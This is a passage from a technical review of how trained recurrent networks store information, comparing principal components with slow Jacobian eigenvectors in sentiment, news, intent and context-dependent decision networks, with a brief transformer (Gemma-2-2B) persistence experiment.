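In the worked case with correlated noise, PC1 lies 13° from the fast mode, and only 5% of the slow eigenvector's squared length lies along PC1. Yet removing PC1 after every update greatly shortens the memory, reducing the time constant of the remaining direction from 99.5 steps to 29. The remaining direction is 13° from the slow eigenvector, so each update moves a little of the activity into PC1, and the projection deletes it. Activity along the remaining direction therefore decays by about 3.4% per step.

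### Slow directions in a transformer

An analysis can recover information about persistence from a recording if it uses the order of the states. In the linear network, the covariance between the state at one step and the state k steps later is JᵏΣ. In the worked case, the autocorrelation along each mode is λᵏ, so after ten steps it is 0.90 for the slow mode and 0.001 for the fast one, however little noise the slow mode receives.

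A preliminary experiment from 2026 used such lagged covariances to find slow directions in Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. Gemma is a transformer, in which each token draws on earlier ones directly through attention. It has no recurrent update from one hidden state to the next, and so no Jacobian of the kind described here. But each layer produces a vector of 2,304 numbers for every token, so the experiment could still measure the persistence of these vectors along the text.

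The experiment used layer 12 and 5,000 web documents. It defined a direction's timescale as the number of tokens after which the autocorrelation along it first fell below a threshold. At least 90% of the top 256 PCs had a timescale of no more than one token, and so did at least 90% of random directions. For directions chosen by lagged covariance, the 90th percentile was 17 tokens, and it fell to one when the tokens were shuffled. About 31 of these directions accounted for 80% of the persistence beyond that of random directions. Their overlap with the PCs was small but well above chance:

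| Number of top PCs | Containment of the 31 slow directions | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 9.0% | 1.3% |
| 128 | 28.7% | 5.6% |
| 256 | 52.1% | 11.1% |

The median principal angle between the slow directions and the top 31 PCs was 81°. PC1 lay inside the slow subspace, and excluding that shared direction reduced the containment from 9% to about 6%. Random directions within the slow subspace had a median timescale of 25 tokens, compared with 1.5 tokens for random directions within the top 31 PCs.

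The removal test seems to contradict this separation. Removing the slow directions from the recorded activity destroyed almost all the persistence along a separate set of slow directions fitted to other documents. Removing the same number of top PCs destroyed just as much, while removing 256 random directions had little effect. Each removed set apparently had 256 directions, so the relevant containment is closer to 52% than to 9%.

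The explanation given for the experiment's result is that slow directions combine many PCs, each of which looks fast on its own. If 95% of a direction's variance is fast and 5% is slow, its autocorrelation drops to about 0.05 almost immediately. A threshold would classify that direction as fast, but removing many such directions could remove most of the slow signal.

The random control is weak because a random set of 256 directions contains about 11% of the total variance on average, while the top 256 PCs contain more than any other set of that size. Persistence may have collapsed only because removing the PCs left little activity. A better control would remove other directions with the same total variance. The test also altered only recorded activity, so it can't show how Gemma would behave without those directions. Many of the slow directions tracked properties of a whole document, such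 as its format or register, which persist through the text even if the model never uses them in a calculation.

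## Line attractors in trained integration networks

In Gemma, the slow directions shared little with the top PCs, but in recurrent networks that classify reviews, most of the variance lies along the Jacobian's slowest direction. Maheswaranathan and colleagues give the clearest account of this agreement because they checked each part of the line-attractor explanation separately.

### Sentiment networks

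They trained three gated architectures (LSTM, GRU and the simpler UGRNN) and a plain recurrent network on each of three datasets: 50,000 IMDB film reviews, 500,000 Yelp reviews and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For each of the twelve combinations, they analyzed the network that performed best on validation data.

The main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Over 1,000 test reviews, the top two or three PCs of its activity explained about 90% of the variance. An untrained LSTM's activity spread over many more dimensions on the same reviews, so the concentration comes from training, not the text. In the plane of the top two PCs, the state starts near the centre and moves towards one end for favourable reviews and towards the other for unfavourable ones.

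That picture suggests a line attractor, but a network without one could produce it too. If the first few positive or negative words pushed the state towards one of two attractors, the states would fill a similar two-ended cloud. With a line attractor, the state must also stay wherever it is along the line when no evidence arrives. To test this, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started the network from states it had visited during the test reviews and ran it with zero input. The state almost stopped moving within a few steps.

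The roughly 500 approximate fixed points in each network lay along a curve whose main axis was parallel to the readout weights. The PCs came from the hidden states alone, but they also captured nearly all the spread of the fixed points, which suggests that the states stay close to this curve. At the fixed points, nearly all modes were stable and only a few had eigenvalues close to one. The slowest mode had a time constant of around 1,000 tokens, several times the length of an average review.

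The slowest right eigenvector closely matched this main axis along the whole curve, as a line attractor requires, and did so far better than random vectors. But random vectors are an easy baseline to beat. In a network of 256 units, their average absolute dot product with a given direction is only about 0.05, compared with 0.64 for random directions within the plane of the top two PCs. An overlap of 0.7 would be unremarkable against this stricter baseline, although one close to 1 would still stand out.

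Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a different test for the left eigenvector, l. They picked 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words using a bag-of-words classifier, which adds up a score for each word and ignores word order. For each word, they computed lᵀJ_inp x, the amount that enters the slowest mode. At fixed points all along the line, the averages for positive and negative words had opposite signs, and the average for neutral words was close to zero. The classifier was separate from the network, so nothing in the procedure forced its word scores to match the left eigenvector.

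The mechanism amounts to counting positive and negative words, and the accuracies fit this. On IMDB, the bag-of-words classifier was 88.5% accurate and the best recurrent network 88.0%. On Yelp, the gated networks beat the classifier's 93.4% by about two points, so they probably make some use of word order (faster modes handle words such as "not").

The plain network trained on Yelp was an exception. Its state oscillated visibly in the PC plot. Its accuracy of 93.0% was the lowest of the four architectures on Yelp and slightly below the bag-of-words classifier's. An oscillation adds variance in its own plane even if it carries no evidence, so the top PCs of such a network are a less reliable guide to what it stores.

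### Why the two methods agree on reviews

Reviews are long, and each starts from the same network state. Suppose each word adds an independent disturbance with variance 1 to a perfect integrator and to a fast mode with λ = 0.5. The variance, averaged over the steps of a 175-word review, is then 88 along the integrator and 1.33 along the fast mode.

The words in a review aren't independent either, because a favourable review contains mostly favourable words. Suppose the average effect of a word is +0.1 in favourable reviews and −0.1 in unfavourable ones, on top of the same random variation. This bias is small compared with the effect of a typical word, but the integrator accumulates it, which raises its average variance from 88 to 191. The fast mode's average variance rises only from 1.33 to 1.37.

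The readout adds to the effect. The training loss falls as the outputs for favourable and unfavourable reviews move apart, so unless the readout weights are large, the states must move far apart along the readout direction, which in these networks is also the direction of the line attractor.

PCA alone would have found the line in these networks, but it would not have shown how long the memory lasts. In the example with independent words, the slow mode accounts for 98.3% of the variance if its time constant is 1,000 steps and 96.5% if it is 100 steps. The two PC plots would look almost the same, although the network with the longer time constant retains far more of the first word's effect.

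PCA also can't show whether the state returns to the line after a disturbance. The eigenvalues of the fast modes show whether it does and how fast. A PC plot shows where a whole review took the state, but not how much each word contributed. The left eigenvector and the input Jacobian together give a signed contribution for every word, including words that appear in none of the recorded reviews.

### Several classes

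A network that sorts news articles into sport, business and world affairs needs more than one running total. It computes one score for each class, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the scores (3, 1, 1) and (5, 3, 3) give the same probabilities. With N mutually exclusive classes, a network can therefore discard the scores' overall level and keep N − 1 differences.

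In *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) first studied networks trained on an artificial language with one evidence word for each class and one neutral word. They labelled each text with the class that had the most evidence words. With three classes, the top two PCs captured more than 97% of the variance in the network's states. The states filled an equilateral triangle, and the fixed points also formed a triangle. Each evidence word moved the state towards a different corner, while the neutral word hardly moved it.

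Networks trained on three categories of real news articles produced a similar but less regular triangle, and four categories produced a tetrahedron. In the artificial language, the pattern continued up to ten classes, and N − 1 dimensions held more than 95% of the variance for N classes. With two classes the shape is a line, as in the sentiment networks.

The Jacobians supported the same count, since with three classes only two modes lasted about as long as a document. Both lay within the plane of the fixed points, which Aitken and colleagues checked by computing the fraction of each right eigenvector that lies in that plane. In networks that predicted star ratings, the two slow eigenvectors were almost entirely inside the plane and the others were nearly perpendicular to it. Which modes count as slow depends on the length of the texts, which averaged 35 words for the news descriptions and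 143 for this version of the Yelp reviews.

A network needs an extra dimension when two labels are not mutually exclusive. Aitken and colleagues trained networks on online comments that could express admiration, approval, both or neither. If a positive score means that an emotion is present, the scores (1, −1) and (3, 1) require different answers, even though both pairs differ by 2. The network therefore has to track two totals instead of only their difference, and its fixed points spread over a plane instead of a line. In an artificial version of the task, the fixed points formed a square for two labels and a cube for three.

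Networks trained on star ratings used only two dimensions, which held more than 98% of the variance, although five exclusive classes could require four. One dimension roughly tracked whether a word was favourable, and the other how strong it was. A word like "okay" therefore counted as evidence for three stars, and one "horrible" had a different effect from several uses of "poor".

Aitken and colleagues could predict these numbers from the training texts. They counted how often each word occurs in each class and applied an SVD to the table of counts. For star ratings, two singular values accounted for more than 95% of the variation, which matches the two slow modes. This is stronger evidence than a count made after looking at the network, because the table contains no information about the network.

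The match depends on the penalty on large weights and on how dimensionality is measured. A stronger penalty reduces the number of dimensions, and a weaker one can increase it. Aitken and colleagues compared several measures of dimensionality and kept the two that agreed best with the theoretical prediction, which partly explains the close fit in their plots. That selection doesn't affect the count of slow eigenvalues.

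### Intent detection

The N − 1 rule describes a network that tracks all the relative scores, but fewer dimensions can be enough to separate N classes. For example, a linear readout can separate seven classes in a plane if each class's states lie at a different corner of a heptagon and each class's readout vector points to that class's corner.

Networks that detect what a user wants from a voice assistant seem to use fewer dimensions in a similar way. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* analyzed networks trained on SNIPS, a set of requests with seven equally common intents, such as playing music or asking about the weather. The rule predicts six dimensions for seven intents. With 20 hidden units, plain and GRU networks needed four PCs to capture 95% of the variance, and LSTMs needed five. If the states had spread equally in all six dimensions of a regular simplex with seven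 corners, four PCs would have captured only 67%. The number of PCs needed also varied with the sizes of the hidden layer and the layer that encodes the words.

These are dimensions of variance, and *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* doesn't report time constants for the modes. It does count the fixed points, using more than 25,000 starting states from test sentences:

| Network | Attractors | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with more | Mean distance of attractors from the origin | Mean distance of saddles with one unstable direction | Mean distance of saddles with two |
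|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 10 units | 5 | 9 | 7 | 3.93 | 3.52 | 3.07 |
| Plain, 16 units | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.73 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| GRU, 10 units | 5 | 6 | 1 | 3.72 | 3.43 | 1.72 |
| GRU, 16 units | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4.71 | 4.27 | 3.29 |

For every sentence, the network's state starts at the origin and moves outwards. On average, the saddles with two unstable directions are closest to the start, those with one are further out, and the attractors are furthest away. This arrangement is consistent with the intent-detection paper's proposal that sentences pass through a hierarchy of fixed points as the network narrows down the options, but the positions alone don't establish it. An experiment like the one with weakened pulses in Sussillo and Barak's memory network could show whether a particular saddle separates two particular intents.

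The final states form seven distinct clusters, but none of the four networks has as many attractors as intents, so at least some intents have no attractor of their own. The network can still classify those sentences because the readout uses the state right after the last word, and the state doesn't need to stay there. The requests are short, whereas the sentiment networks have to hold their memory for more than a hundred words. A state's position along the PCs doesn't show whether it is stable.

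Unequal classes cause a separate problem for PCA. The same paper describes a 64-unit GRU trained on ATIS, a set of airline enquiries in which almost three quarters of the sentences are about flights. Nine PCs accounted for 95% of the variance for the 16 intents analysed. The rarest intents didn't form separate clusters, and the network never correctly identified a question about in-flight meals, an intent with six training examples.

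The cluster measurements, however, used only the nine retained PCs. Questions about meals made up 6 of the 888 test sentences, so a direction that separated them from the rest would add almost nothing to the total variance and could easily have been discarded. Repeating the measurement in all 64 dimensions, or giving each intent equal weight in the PCA, would show whether the network fails to separate the rare intents or the projection removes the separation.

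### Selecting one of two inputs

PCs and right eigenvectors can agree on the main direction without showing how a network selects which of two inputs to add up. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, studied a task that requires this selection, using monkeys and a trained network. The monkeys judged either the motion or the colour of moving dots, and the network received the two noisy inputs and the context signal described earlier. At the end of each trial, the network's output had to be +1 or −1, depending on the evidence in the relevant input.

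The context signal changes the network's set of fixed points. It does not weaken the irrelevant input, so both inputs push the state equally hard in both contexts. Mante and colleagues found one approximate line attractor in the motion context and another in the colour context. The two never exist at the same time, and they lie in different parts of state space but run in nearly the same direction. Each line has an attractor at either end, one for each choice. At the fixed points between these attractors, the Jacobian of the continuous-time network had one eigenvalue close to zero, and all the others were strongly negative.

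To see how the network ignores an input, they placed it at a fixed point and gave it a brief pulse of motion or colour. In both contexts, both pulses moved the state a substantial distance along the line. The decay of the fast modes then carried the state further along the line if the pulse was relevant, and back to its starting point if it was irrelevant.

A network with two units can do the same. Let the line run along the first unit, (1, 0), and let context change the sign of one connection:

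J (motion context) = [[1, 0.5], [0, 0.5]]

J (colour context) = [[1, −0.5], [0, 0.5]]

The right eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 is (1, 0) in both contexts. The left eigenvector is (1, 1) in the motion context and (1, −1) in the colour context. Suppose a motion pulse moves the state from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and a colour pulse moves it from (0, 0) to (0.5, −0.5). Either pulse initially moves the state by 0.5 along the line. After a motion pulse in the motion context, the state continues through (0.75, 0.25) and (0.875, 0.125) towards (1, 0), where it stays. In the colour context, it returns through (0.25, 0.25) and (0.125, 0.125) towards (0, 0). After a colour pulse, the state returns towards (0, 0) in the motion context and approaches (1, 0) in the colour context.

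As in the earlier comparison of projections, only an input's dot product with the left eigenvector predicts what stays in memory. For the motion pulse, this product is 1 in the motion context and 0 in the colour context. Mante and colleagues call this eigenvector the selection vector. In their network, it was parallel to the relevant input and perpendicular to the irrelevant one at fixed points all along both line attractors.

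This mechanism is hard to see in the variance. If the two inputs to the two-unit network are independent white noise with variance one, and the motion context lasts for 100 steps, about 99% of the variance lies along the line. The perpendicular direction, which an analyst needs in order to see the two inputs separately, holds about 1%. A PCA with a 95% threshold would keep one dimension and miss the selection, and so would a ranking of right eigenvectors by time constant.

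The exact proportions in a larger network depend on where the line ends and how strong the inputs are. For the monkey recordings, Mante and colleagues plot the variance along each axis over time instead of giving a single percentage. Their activity plots stretch the motion and colour axes relative to the choice axis, which suggests that the activity moved considerably less along the two input axes. In one of the two monkeys, the colour axis accounted for a small fraction of the variance.

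For the monkey data, Mante and colleagues first used PCA to reduce noise, keeping 12 PCs. Within that space, they used regression to find the directions that best predicted choice, motion, colour and context. Each of these four axes combined several PCs, so no single PC represented a single variable.

They then tested the regression on the trained network, where they knew the correct answer. The choice axis closely matched the line attractor in both contexts. The axis for an input matched the network's true input weights when that input was irrelevant, but turned towards the line attractor when it was relevant, because most of a relevant input's accumulated effect lies along the line. With only recordings, the regression therefore gives a good estimate of the slow right eigenvector, a biased estimate of the input weights, and no estimate of the left eigenvector.

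A prominent choice axis also doesn't prove that there is a line attractor. In a variant of the network, Mante and colleagues used only strong stimuli and no internal noise, so the network could decide without adding up evidence for long. This network had a saddle between two attractors instead of a line attractor. Activity still moved along a single choice axis, and the left eigenvector still selected the input. But a state between the two choices quickly drifted to one of them, whereas on a line attractor it would have held its position.

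### Changing the input or the selection vector

A network can also use context to change the input itself. Pagan and colleagues worked out how to separate the two possibilities. Let s be the selection vector and i the displacement that a pulse causes, so that the pulse finally moves the state by s·i along the line. Comparing the context in which the pulse is relevant with the one in which it isn't gives

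s_rel·i_rel − s_irr·i_irr = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī

where Δ stands for the difference between the contexts and a bar for the average over them. The term s̄·Δi is the contribution of a change in the input, and Δs·ī is the contribution of a change in the selection vector. The change in the input can be divided further, into a part parallel to the line (direct input modulation) and a part perpendicular to it (indirect input modulation). Any network that solves the task with parallel lines in the two contexts uses some mixture of these three.

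In the two-unit network, each of them can do the whole job alone:

| What context changes | s when relevant / irrelevant | i when relevant / irrelevant | Position along the line right after the pulse | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection vector | (1, 1) / (1, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) / (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 / 0 |
| Input, perpendicular to the line | (1, 1) / (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) / (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 / 0 |
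| Input, parallel to the line | (1, 1) / (1, 1) | (1, 0) / (0, 0) | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

If context changes the component of the input parallel to the line, relevant and irrelevant pulses immediately have different effects. If context changes the selection vector or the perpendicular component of the input, the difference starts at zero and grows as the fast modes decay. In this example, these last two mechanisms produce exactly the same movement along the line at every step, so someone who observes only that movement can't tell them apart.

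Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of 100 units from different random starting weights. Most relied mainly on changes in the selection vector, as Mante and colleagues had proposed. The analysis by Mante and colleagues could not have reached any other conclusion, because it linearized the activations before the nonlinearity, where an input always has the same direction. Pagan and colleagues linearized the firing rates, so their analysis could have contradicted the proposal.

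They also adjusted the weights of trained networks to produce any mixture they wanted. The adjusted networks still solved the task, and their average trajectories along the choice and input axes all resembled those from the animals. The resemblance between trained networks and brains had been an important argument for the selection vector, but it doesn't favour the selection vector over the alternatives. Training by gradient descent usually arrives at one corner of the space of possible solutions.

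Pagan and colleagues trained rats to judge either the location or the pitch of a rapid series of sound pulses. Because they knew the timing of each pulse, they could estimate how a single one moved the activity along the choice axis. In recordings from seven rats, the choice axes in the two contexts were on average only 1.6° apart, which supports the assumption of parallel lines. A straight line accounted for 73.3% of the variance in choice-related activity during the sounds. That figure excludes responses to the sounds themselves, so it can't be used to compare the line with the input directions.

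The rats differed in how quickly the effects of relevant and irrelevant pulses separated, and so in how much they relied on direct changes to the input. Even within one rat, the speed for location didn't predict the speed for pitch. The theory also predicts that if the separation takes time, a sound just before the decision should influence behaviour nearly equally whether or not it is relevant, while an earlier sound's influence should differ clearly between the two contexts. If the separation is immediate, the difference between contexts shouldn't depend on when the sound occurs. The neural and behavioural measures were negatively correlated, as the theory predicts (r = −0.73), even though Pagan and colleagues took them from different halves of the sound sequence.

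The rat data can't separate a change in the selection vector from an indirect change in the input, for the reason shown in the table. The monkey data leave the same question open. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted linear models to the recordings and found that a model with context-dependent recurrent dynamics performed as well as one with slightly different inputs in each context. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* starts from this question and uses simplified networks to look for evidence that could answer it. Pagan and colleagues expect progress from recording many neurons simultaneously and inferring the dynamics from those recordings, which could provide an estimate of the selection vector in each context.

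## Computation in directions of low variance

In the two-unit selection network, the direction that separates the two inputs holds only about 1% of the variance, yet the network can't do its task without it. Networks trained on reviews have similar directions. "Good" raises the running total, but "not good" should lower it, so these networks have to store the "not" for a few words. They store it in directions that a plot of the top two PCs leaves out.

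### Negation and emphasis

*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* starts from a gap in the line-attractor explanation, which does not account for word order. A network that only adds up word scores gives the same answer however the words are arranged. But when Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled the words of each test review, the accuracy of their best network, a GRU trained on Yelp reviews, fell by about 4%, to close to that of a bag-of-words classifier.

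A network with two units shows how word order can matter. Let h₁ be the running total and h₂ a short memory for "not":

h₁(t+1) = h₁(t) + (1 − 2h₂(t))·v(t)

h₂(t+1) = 0.7·h₂(t) + n(t)

Here v(t) is +1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and 0 for any other word, and n(t) is 1 for "not" and 0 otherwise. If h₂ is zero, "good" adds 1 to the total. Right after "not", h₂ is 1 and "good" subtracts 1. With one neutral word in between, h₂ has fallen to 0.7 and "good" subtracts only 0.4. With two, "good" has almost no effect.

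Without input, the states with h₂ = 0 form a line attractor. The Jacobian there has eigenvalue 1 along h₁ and 0.7 along h₂, so perturbations along h₂ decay with a time constant of 2.8 steps. If one word in ten is "good" or "bad", with equal probability, and one in fifty is "not", then h₂ holds about 0.5% of the variance over reviews of 175 words. PCA and a ranking by time constant both put h₂ last.

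The linearized update doesn't show what h₂ does, either. h₂ affects the total through the term −2h₂v, whose derivative with respect to h₂ is −2v, which is zero if the analyst linearizes at zero input. The linear approximation therefore adds the effects of "not" and "good", and the total goes up after "not good". The input Jacobian reveals the role of h₂ if the analyst computes it at more than one state. The derivative of the next total with respect to v is 1 on the line attractor and −1 right after "not".

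Maheswaranathan and Sussillo searched for changes of this kind:

1. Start the network at a fixed point h\* on the line attractor and give it a single word. Call the resulting state h_mod.
2. Compute the input Jacobian at h_mod and at h\*, with zero input in both cases, and subtract one from the other.
3. Measure the size of the difference by the square root of the sum of its squared entries (the Frobenius norm). A large value means that the word changes how the network responds to the next one.
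4. Repeat this for the 10,000 most common words, and keep those with a value above 0.1.
5. Run PCA on the states h_mod that these words produce, and make the resulting directions perpendicular to the line attractor.

They describe the threshold of 0.1 as arbitrary but report that their results don't depend much on it. The words above it included the expected "not", "never" and "definitely", but also "zero" and "poisoning". "Zero" makes sense in this dataset because reviewers write "zero stars", and the network's response to "stars" changed strongly when the state moved in the direction that "zero" pushed it.

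Two components accounted for 96.2% of the variance of the states after modifier words. Negating words lay in one part of this plane and intensifying words in another. After a modifier, the state returned to the line attractor within five to ten words. The mean time constants were 2.6 tokens along the first component and 4.3 along the second. With a time constant of 4.3 tokens, about 10% of the displacement remains after ten words, so the paper's claim that modifiers act for "tens of tokens" seems overstated.

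The 96.2% can't be compared with the 90% of variance that the top two or three PCs explain in an ordinary recording, because the two figures describe different sets of states. Here, the input Jacobian selects the states, all of which follow a modifier, and PCA then summarizes them. In an ordinary recording, most states follow words that modify nothing, and the long excursions along the line attractor dominate the covariance matrix. So PCA can find these directions quite easily once the states are selected by a criterion other than variance.

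The hybrid still has a weakness of PCA, because its last step ranks directions by how far modifiers push the state, not by how much the push changes the response to later words. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo addressed this with a second model, which describes the input Jacobian after a modifier as

J_inp(h_mod) ≈ J_inp(h\*) + Σₚ (mₚ·(h_mod − h\*)) Aₚ

Each mₚ is a direction in state space, and each Aₚ is a fixed matrix that describes how displacement in that direction changes the response to every word. In the two-unit example, a single term is exact. In the GRU, one term captured 83% of the variation in the input Jacobian across modifier words, two captured 96% and three captured 98%. The agreement with the two-dimensional plane is reassuring, but the analysis held h\* constant throughout, so it doesn't show whether "not" works the same way after ten favourable sentences as it does near the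 middle of the line.

### Removing the modifier directions

To test whether the network needs these directions, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo projected the state out of a three-dimensional modifier subspace after every word. The network still added up favourable and unfavourable words, but it treated "not awesome" and "extremely awesome" the same as "awesome". Over the whole test set, accuracy fell about as much as when they shuffled the words. Removing three random dimensions had a negligible effect.

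Because the modifier subspace is perpendicular to the line attractor, the loss of accuracy is unlikely to come from deleting the running total. As in the Gemma experiment, the random control is weak because random directions contain very little activity.

They used the two-dimensional subspace in a smaller experiment on the beginning of reviews. The network's initial state, which training also adjusts, lies far from the line attractor, in a region where the network responds as it would just after the word "extremely". The first words of a review therefore have a larger effect. Projecting only this initial state out of the two-dimensional subspace lowered test accuracy slightly, by 0.17%, or 68 reviews, while projecting it out of a random plane did not lower accuracy.

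In the network trained on artificial reviews, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo related the modifier directions to the Jacobian's eigenvectors by comparing the displacement each modifier causes with the left eigenvectors at the nearest fixed point. The displacement after "extremely" lined up best with one very fast mode, and the displacement after "not" with a fast oscillating pair. When they deleted the state's component in the very fast mode, "extremely" no longer affected the next word. Deleting the component in the oscillating pair removed the effect of "not".

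The eigenvectors at a fixed point include the modifier directions. But a network of this size has dozens of fast modes, and the eigenvectors alone don't show which ones matter. The researchers could identify the right ones only because they already had a displacement to compare them with.

The GRU trained on Yelp reviews also uses modes between these extremes. Two of them, with time constants of about 7 and 20 tokens, temporarily exaggerate the effect of each favourable or unfavourable word on the output. The exaggeration fades over about 50 tokens, so only words near the end of a review have an exaggerated effect on the prediction. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo gave the exaggeration time to fade by adding 50 blank tokens to every review, and the network then misclassified 20 more test reviews.

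They checked how complete this account is by adding the same effects to a bag-of-words classifier. Adding modifier words whose effects decayed, and extra weight for words at the beginning and end of the review, raised its accuracy on Yelp from 93.57% to 95.63%. This closed about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%. An LSTM had a similar modifier subspace. A plain recurrent network had no clear modifier subspace, and shuffling the words hardly affected its accuracy.

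### Output outside the leading components

Modifier directions hold little variance because modifiers are infrequent and their effects are brief. The direction that a network's output depends on may also hold little variance, even though the network uses that direction at every step.

In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues explain this with one equation. If w is the vector of readout weights, the output is

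z(t) = w·h(t) = ρ(t) ‖w‖ ‖h(t)‖

where ‖w‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths of the two vectors and ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. (They write x for the state.) The task fixes z. If ‖h‖ stays about the same, larger readout weights require a smaller ρ.

Suppose the output has to be 1 and the state has length 10. With readout weights of length 0.2, ρ must be 0.5, which is an angle of 60° between the weights and the state. Readout weights of length 10 would give an output of 100 if they pointed along the state, so ρ must be 0.01, an angle of 89.4°. The top PCs are the directions in which the state moves most, so these longer weights have to be nearly perpendicular to them.

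The network could also compensate for large readout weights by keeping its activity small. Schuessler and colleagues argue that such solutions are unstable, and they added noise during training to rule them out. With this noise, the activity had a similar magnitude across networks and tasks, so ρ had to change instead. Without noise, training with large readout weights can produce unstable solutions that are neither aligned nor oblique.

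Their main example is a task based on an experiment in which monkeys turned a pedal by hand. The network has two outputs, which must trace a circle clockwise or anticlockwise depending on a pulse at the start. They trained one network with small readout weights and one with large ones:

| | Small readout weights (aligned) | Large readout weights (oblique) |
|---|---|---|
| PCs needed for 90% of the variance | 4 | 5 |
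| Fit of the output from the top two PCs (R²) | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| PCs needed for R² above 0.9 | 2 or fewer | 8 |

R² is the share of the output's variance that a linear fit reproduces. The two networks have nearly the same dimensionality by the usual measure, but a researcher who kept enough PCs for 90% of the variance would fail to reconstruct the second network's output.

A plot of the second network's top two PCs would be misleading. In that plane, the state rotates in the same direction on clockwise and anticlockwise trials, although the outputs rotate in opposite directions. The opposite rotations occur only in PCs with little variance. Recordings from the monkeys' motor cortex show the same mismatch between the leading PCs and muscle activity.

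Schuessler and colleagues repeated the comparison on five tasks, with five networks for each task and each initial size of readout weights. This time they also trained the readout weights. Small readout weights grew somewhat but stayed much smaller than the large ones, and the initial size determined the regime. Networks with large readout weights needed slightly more PCs to capture 90% of the variance and many more to reconstruct the output. The effect on a plot depends on the task. In the network that stores bits, large readout weights made the activity noisier but didn't change its overall arrangement. The differences were also less pronounced when the recurrent weights started small.

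According to Schuessler and colleagues, the default settings of standard software give large readout weights. The top two PCs of a network trained with those settings may therefore capture activity that has little to do with the output. A researcher can check this with one regression of the output on those PCs.

A ranking by time constant probably wouldn't help in such a network. Schuessler and colleagues argue that the feedback that sustains the activity runs along the largest PCs, so the noise-suppressing feedback along the readout weights largely doesn't affect it. To test this, they displaced the state once in different directions and let the network continue. In the oblique network trained on the cycling task, a displacement along the readout weights drove one output to about 80, but the network soon returned to its normal cycle. A displacement of the same size along PC1 permanently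 shifted the cycle in time. In the aligned network, both displacements had lasting effects. Across the five tasks, oblique networks were consistently less sensitive to displacements along the readout weights than along the top PCs.

In an oblique network, the slow directions and the top PCs may therefore agree but both fail to capture the output. An analyst can solve this by using the trained network's readout weights, which are known, as an axis.

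In brain recordings, researchers usually have to estimate the readout weights. Schuessler and colleagues did this for several published datasets by fitting hand or finger velocity to the activity of motor cortex. In the pedal experiment, ρ was between 0.04 and 0.07, and reconstructing the velocity took 70% to 80% as many PCs as capturing 90% of the variance. In experiments where monkeys moved a cursor through a brain–computer interface, ρ was between 0.17 and 0.23, and in the two largest datasets that proportion was only 3% to 6%. The comparison is suggestive but biased towards the expected result, because the experimenters in the cursor experiments set the readout weights themselves and typically chose them from within the leading PCs.

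### Large weights and large activity

A direction can account for much of the variance in a network's weights without having much effect on its activity. An SVD writes the recurrent weight matrix as a sum of components s·uvᵀ. If r is the vector of firing rates, each component adds s(v·r)u to the units' input. A component with s = 5 and v·r = 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.5, while one with s = 1 and v·r = 3 adds a vector of length 3. The first accounts for 25 times as much variance in the weights, but the second contributes six times as much to the input.

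This discrepancy matters for the networks of Krause and colleagues, where one integration network needed 88 of its highest-variance weight components, but 15 operative dimensions were enough on average. ("Enough" allows up to four times the error of the intact network.)

At each sampled state, they looked for the unit vector a whose removal changes the next state most, where removing a means replacing W by

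Ŵ = W − a(aᵀW)

They scaled the vectors from all the states by the size of the change and combined them with an SVD.

For this type of network, removing a deletes the vector a(a·Wr) from the recurrent input Wr. The length of this vector, |a·Wr|, is greatest when a points along Wr and zero when a is perpendicular to Wr. Each sampled state therefore contributes only one vector, its recurrent input, and the SVD finds the directions in which that input is largest over all the states. These directions, the operative dimensions, are the principal components of the recurrent input, except that the mean isn't subtracted.

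The comparison between 15 and 88 shows that large weights are a poor guide to what a network does. It does not show the same for large activity, because operative dimensions depend on how large the recurrent input is in each direction. When activity changes slowly, the units' activations are close to the recurrent input plus the external input, so operative dimensions and ordinary PCs may be quite similar. Krause and colleagues note that the number of operative dimensions is closely tied to the dimensionality of the firing rates.

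These results still give some evidence for computation in directions of low variance. The integration and sine-wave networks both needed more operative dimensions than the number of PCs that held 95% of the activity variance, so some of the necessary directions probably lie in the last 5% of the variance. A direct test would restrict the activity to its top PCs, as described earlier, instead of restricting the weights.

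The choice of sampled states also matters. When Krause and colleagues sampled random states instead of states on the network's trajectories, the resulting dimensions performed much worse. Dimensions computed from trials in one context of the integration task worked poorly in the other, but dimensions from trials that ended in one choice worked fairly well for the other. The network seems to use different parts of its weights to select each input, but largely the same parts to move towards either decision.

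### Corrections in a path integrator

In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan tested both the activity and the weights of a network that controls an agent on a linear track. The network receives the agent's speed at each step, and the agent earns a reward by stopping in a zone halfway along the track. On half of the training trials, no cue marks the zone, so the agent must estimate its location by adding up its speeds (path integration). Hawes and Nolan trained the agents by reinforcement learning and describe one in detail, with checks on many others.

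The top two PCs formed a loop that followed the agent's location, and they controlled its behaviour. When Hawes and Nolan held these PCs at their values for a location at the reward zone, the agent stopped all along the track, but with the values for a distant location it never stopped. Fixed-point analysis revealed a line attractor, within the subspace PCA would select, that preserved the location while the agent stood still without a reward.

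The rest of the computation is spread more widely. Hawes and Nolan held some PCs at zero throughout the trial, and separately rebuilt the recurrent weights from a limited number of their largest components:

| What the network kept | Result |
|---|---|
| First 4 PCs of activity | Tracked location, but performed the task poorly |
| First 15 PCs of activity | More than 99% of rewards at the speeds used in training |
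| More than 35 PCs of activity | Needed for more than 99% of rewards at new speeds |
| 5 largest weight components | More than 75% of rewards at the speeds used in training |
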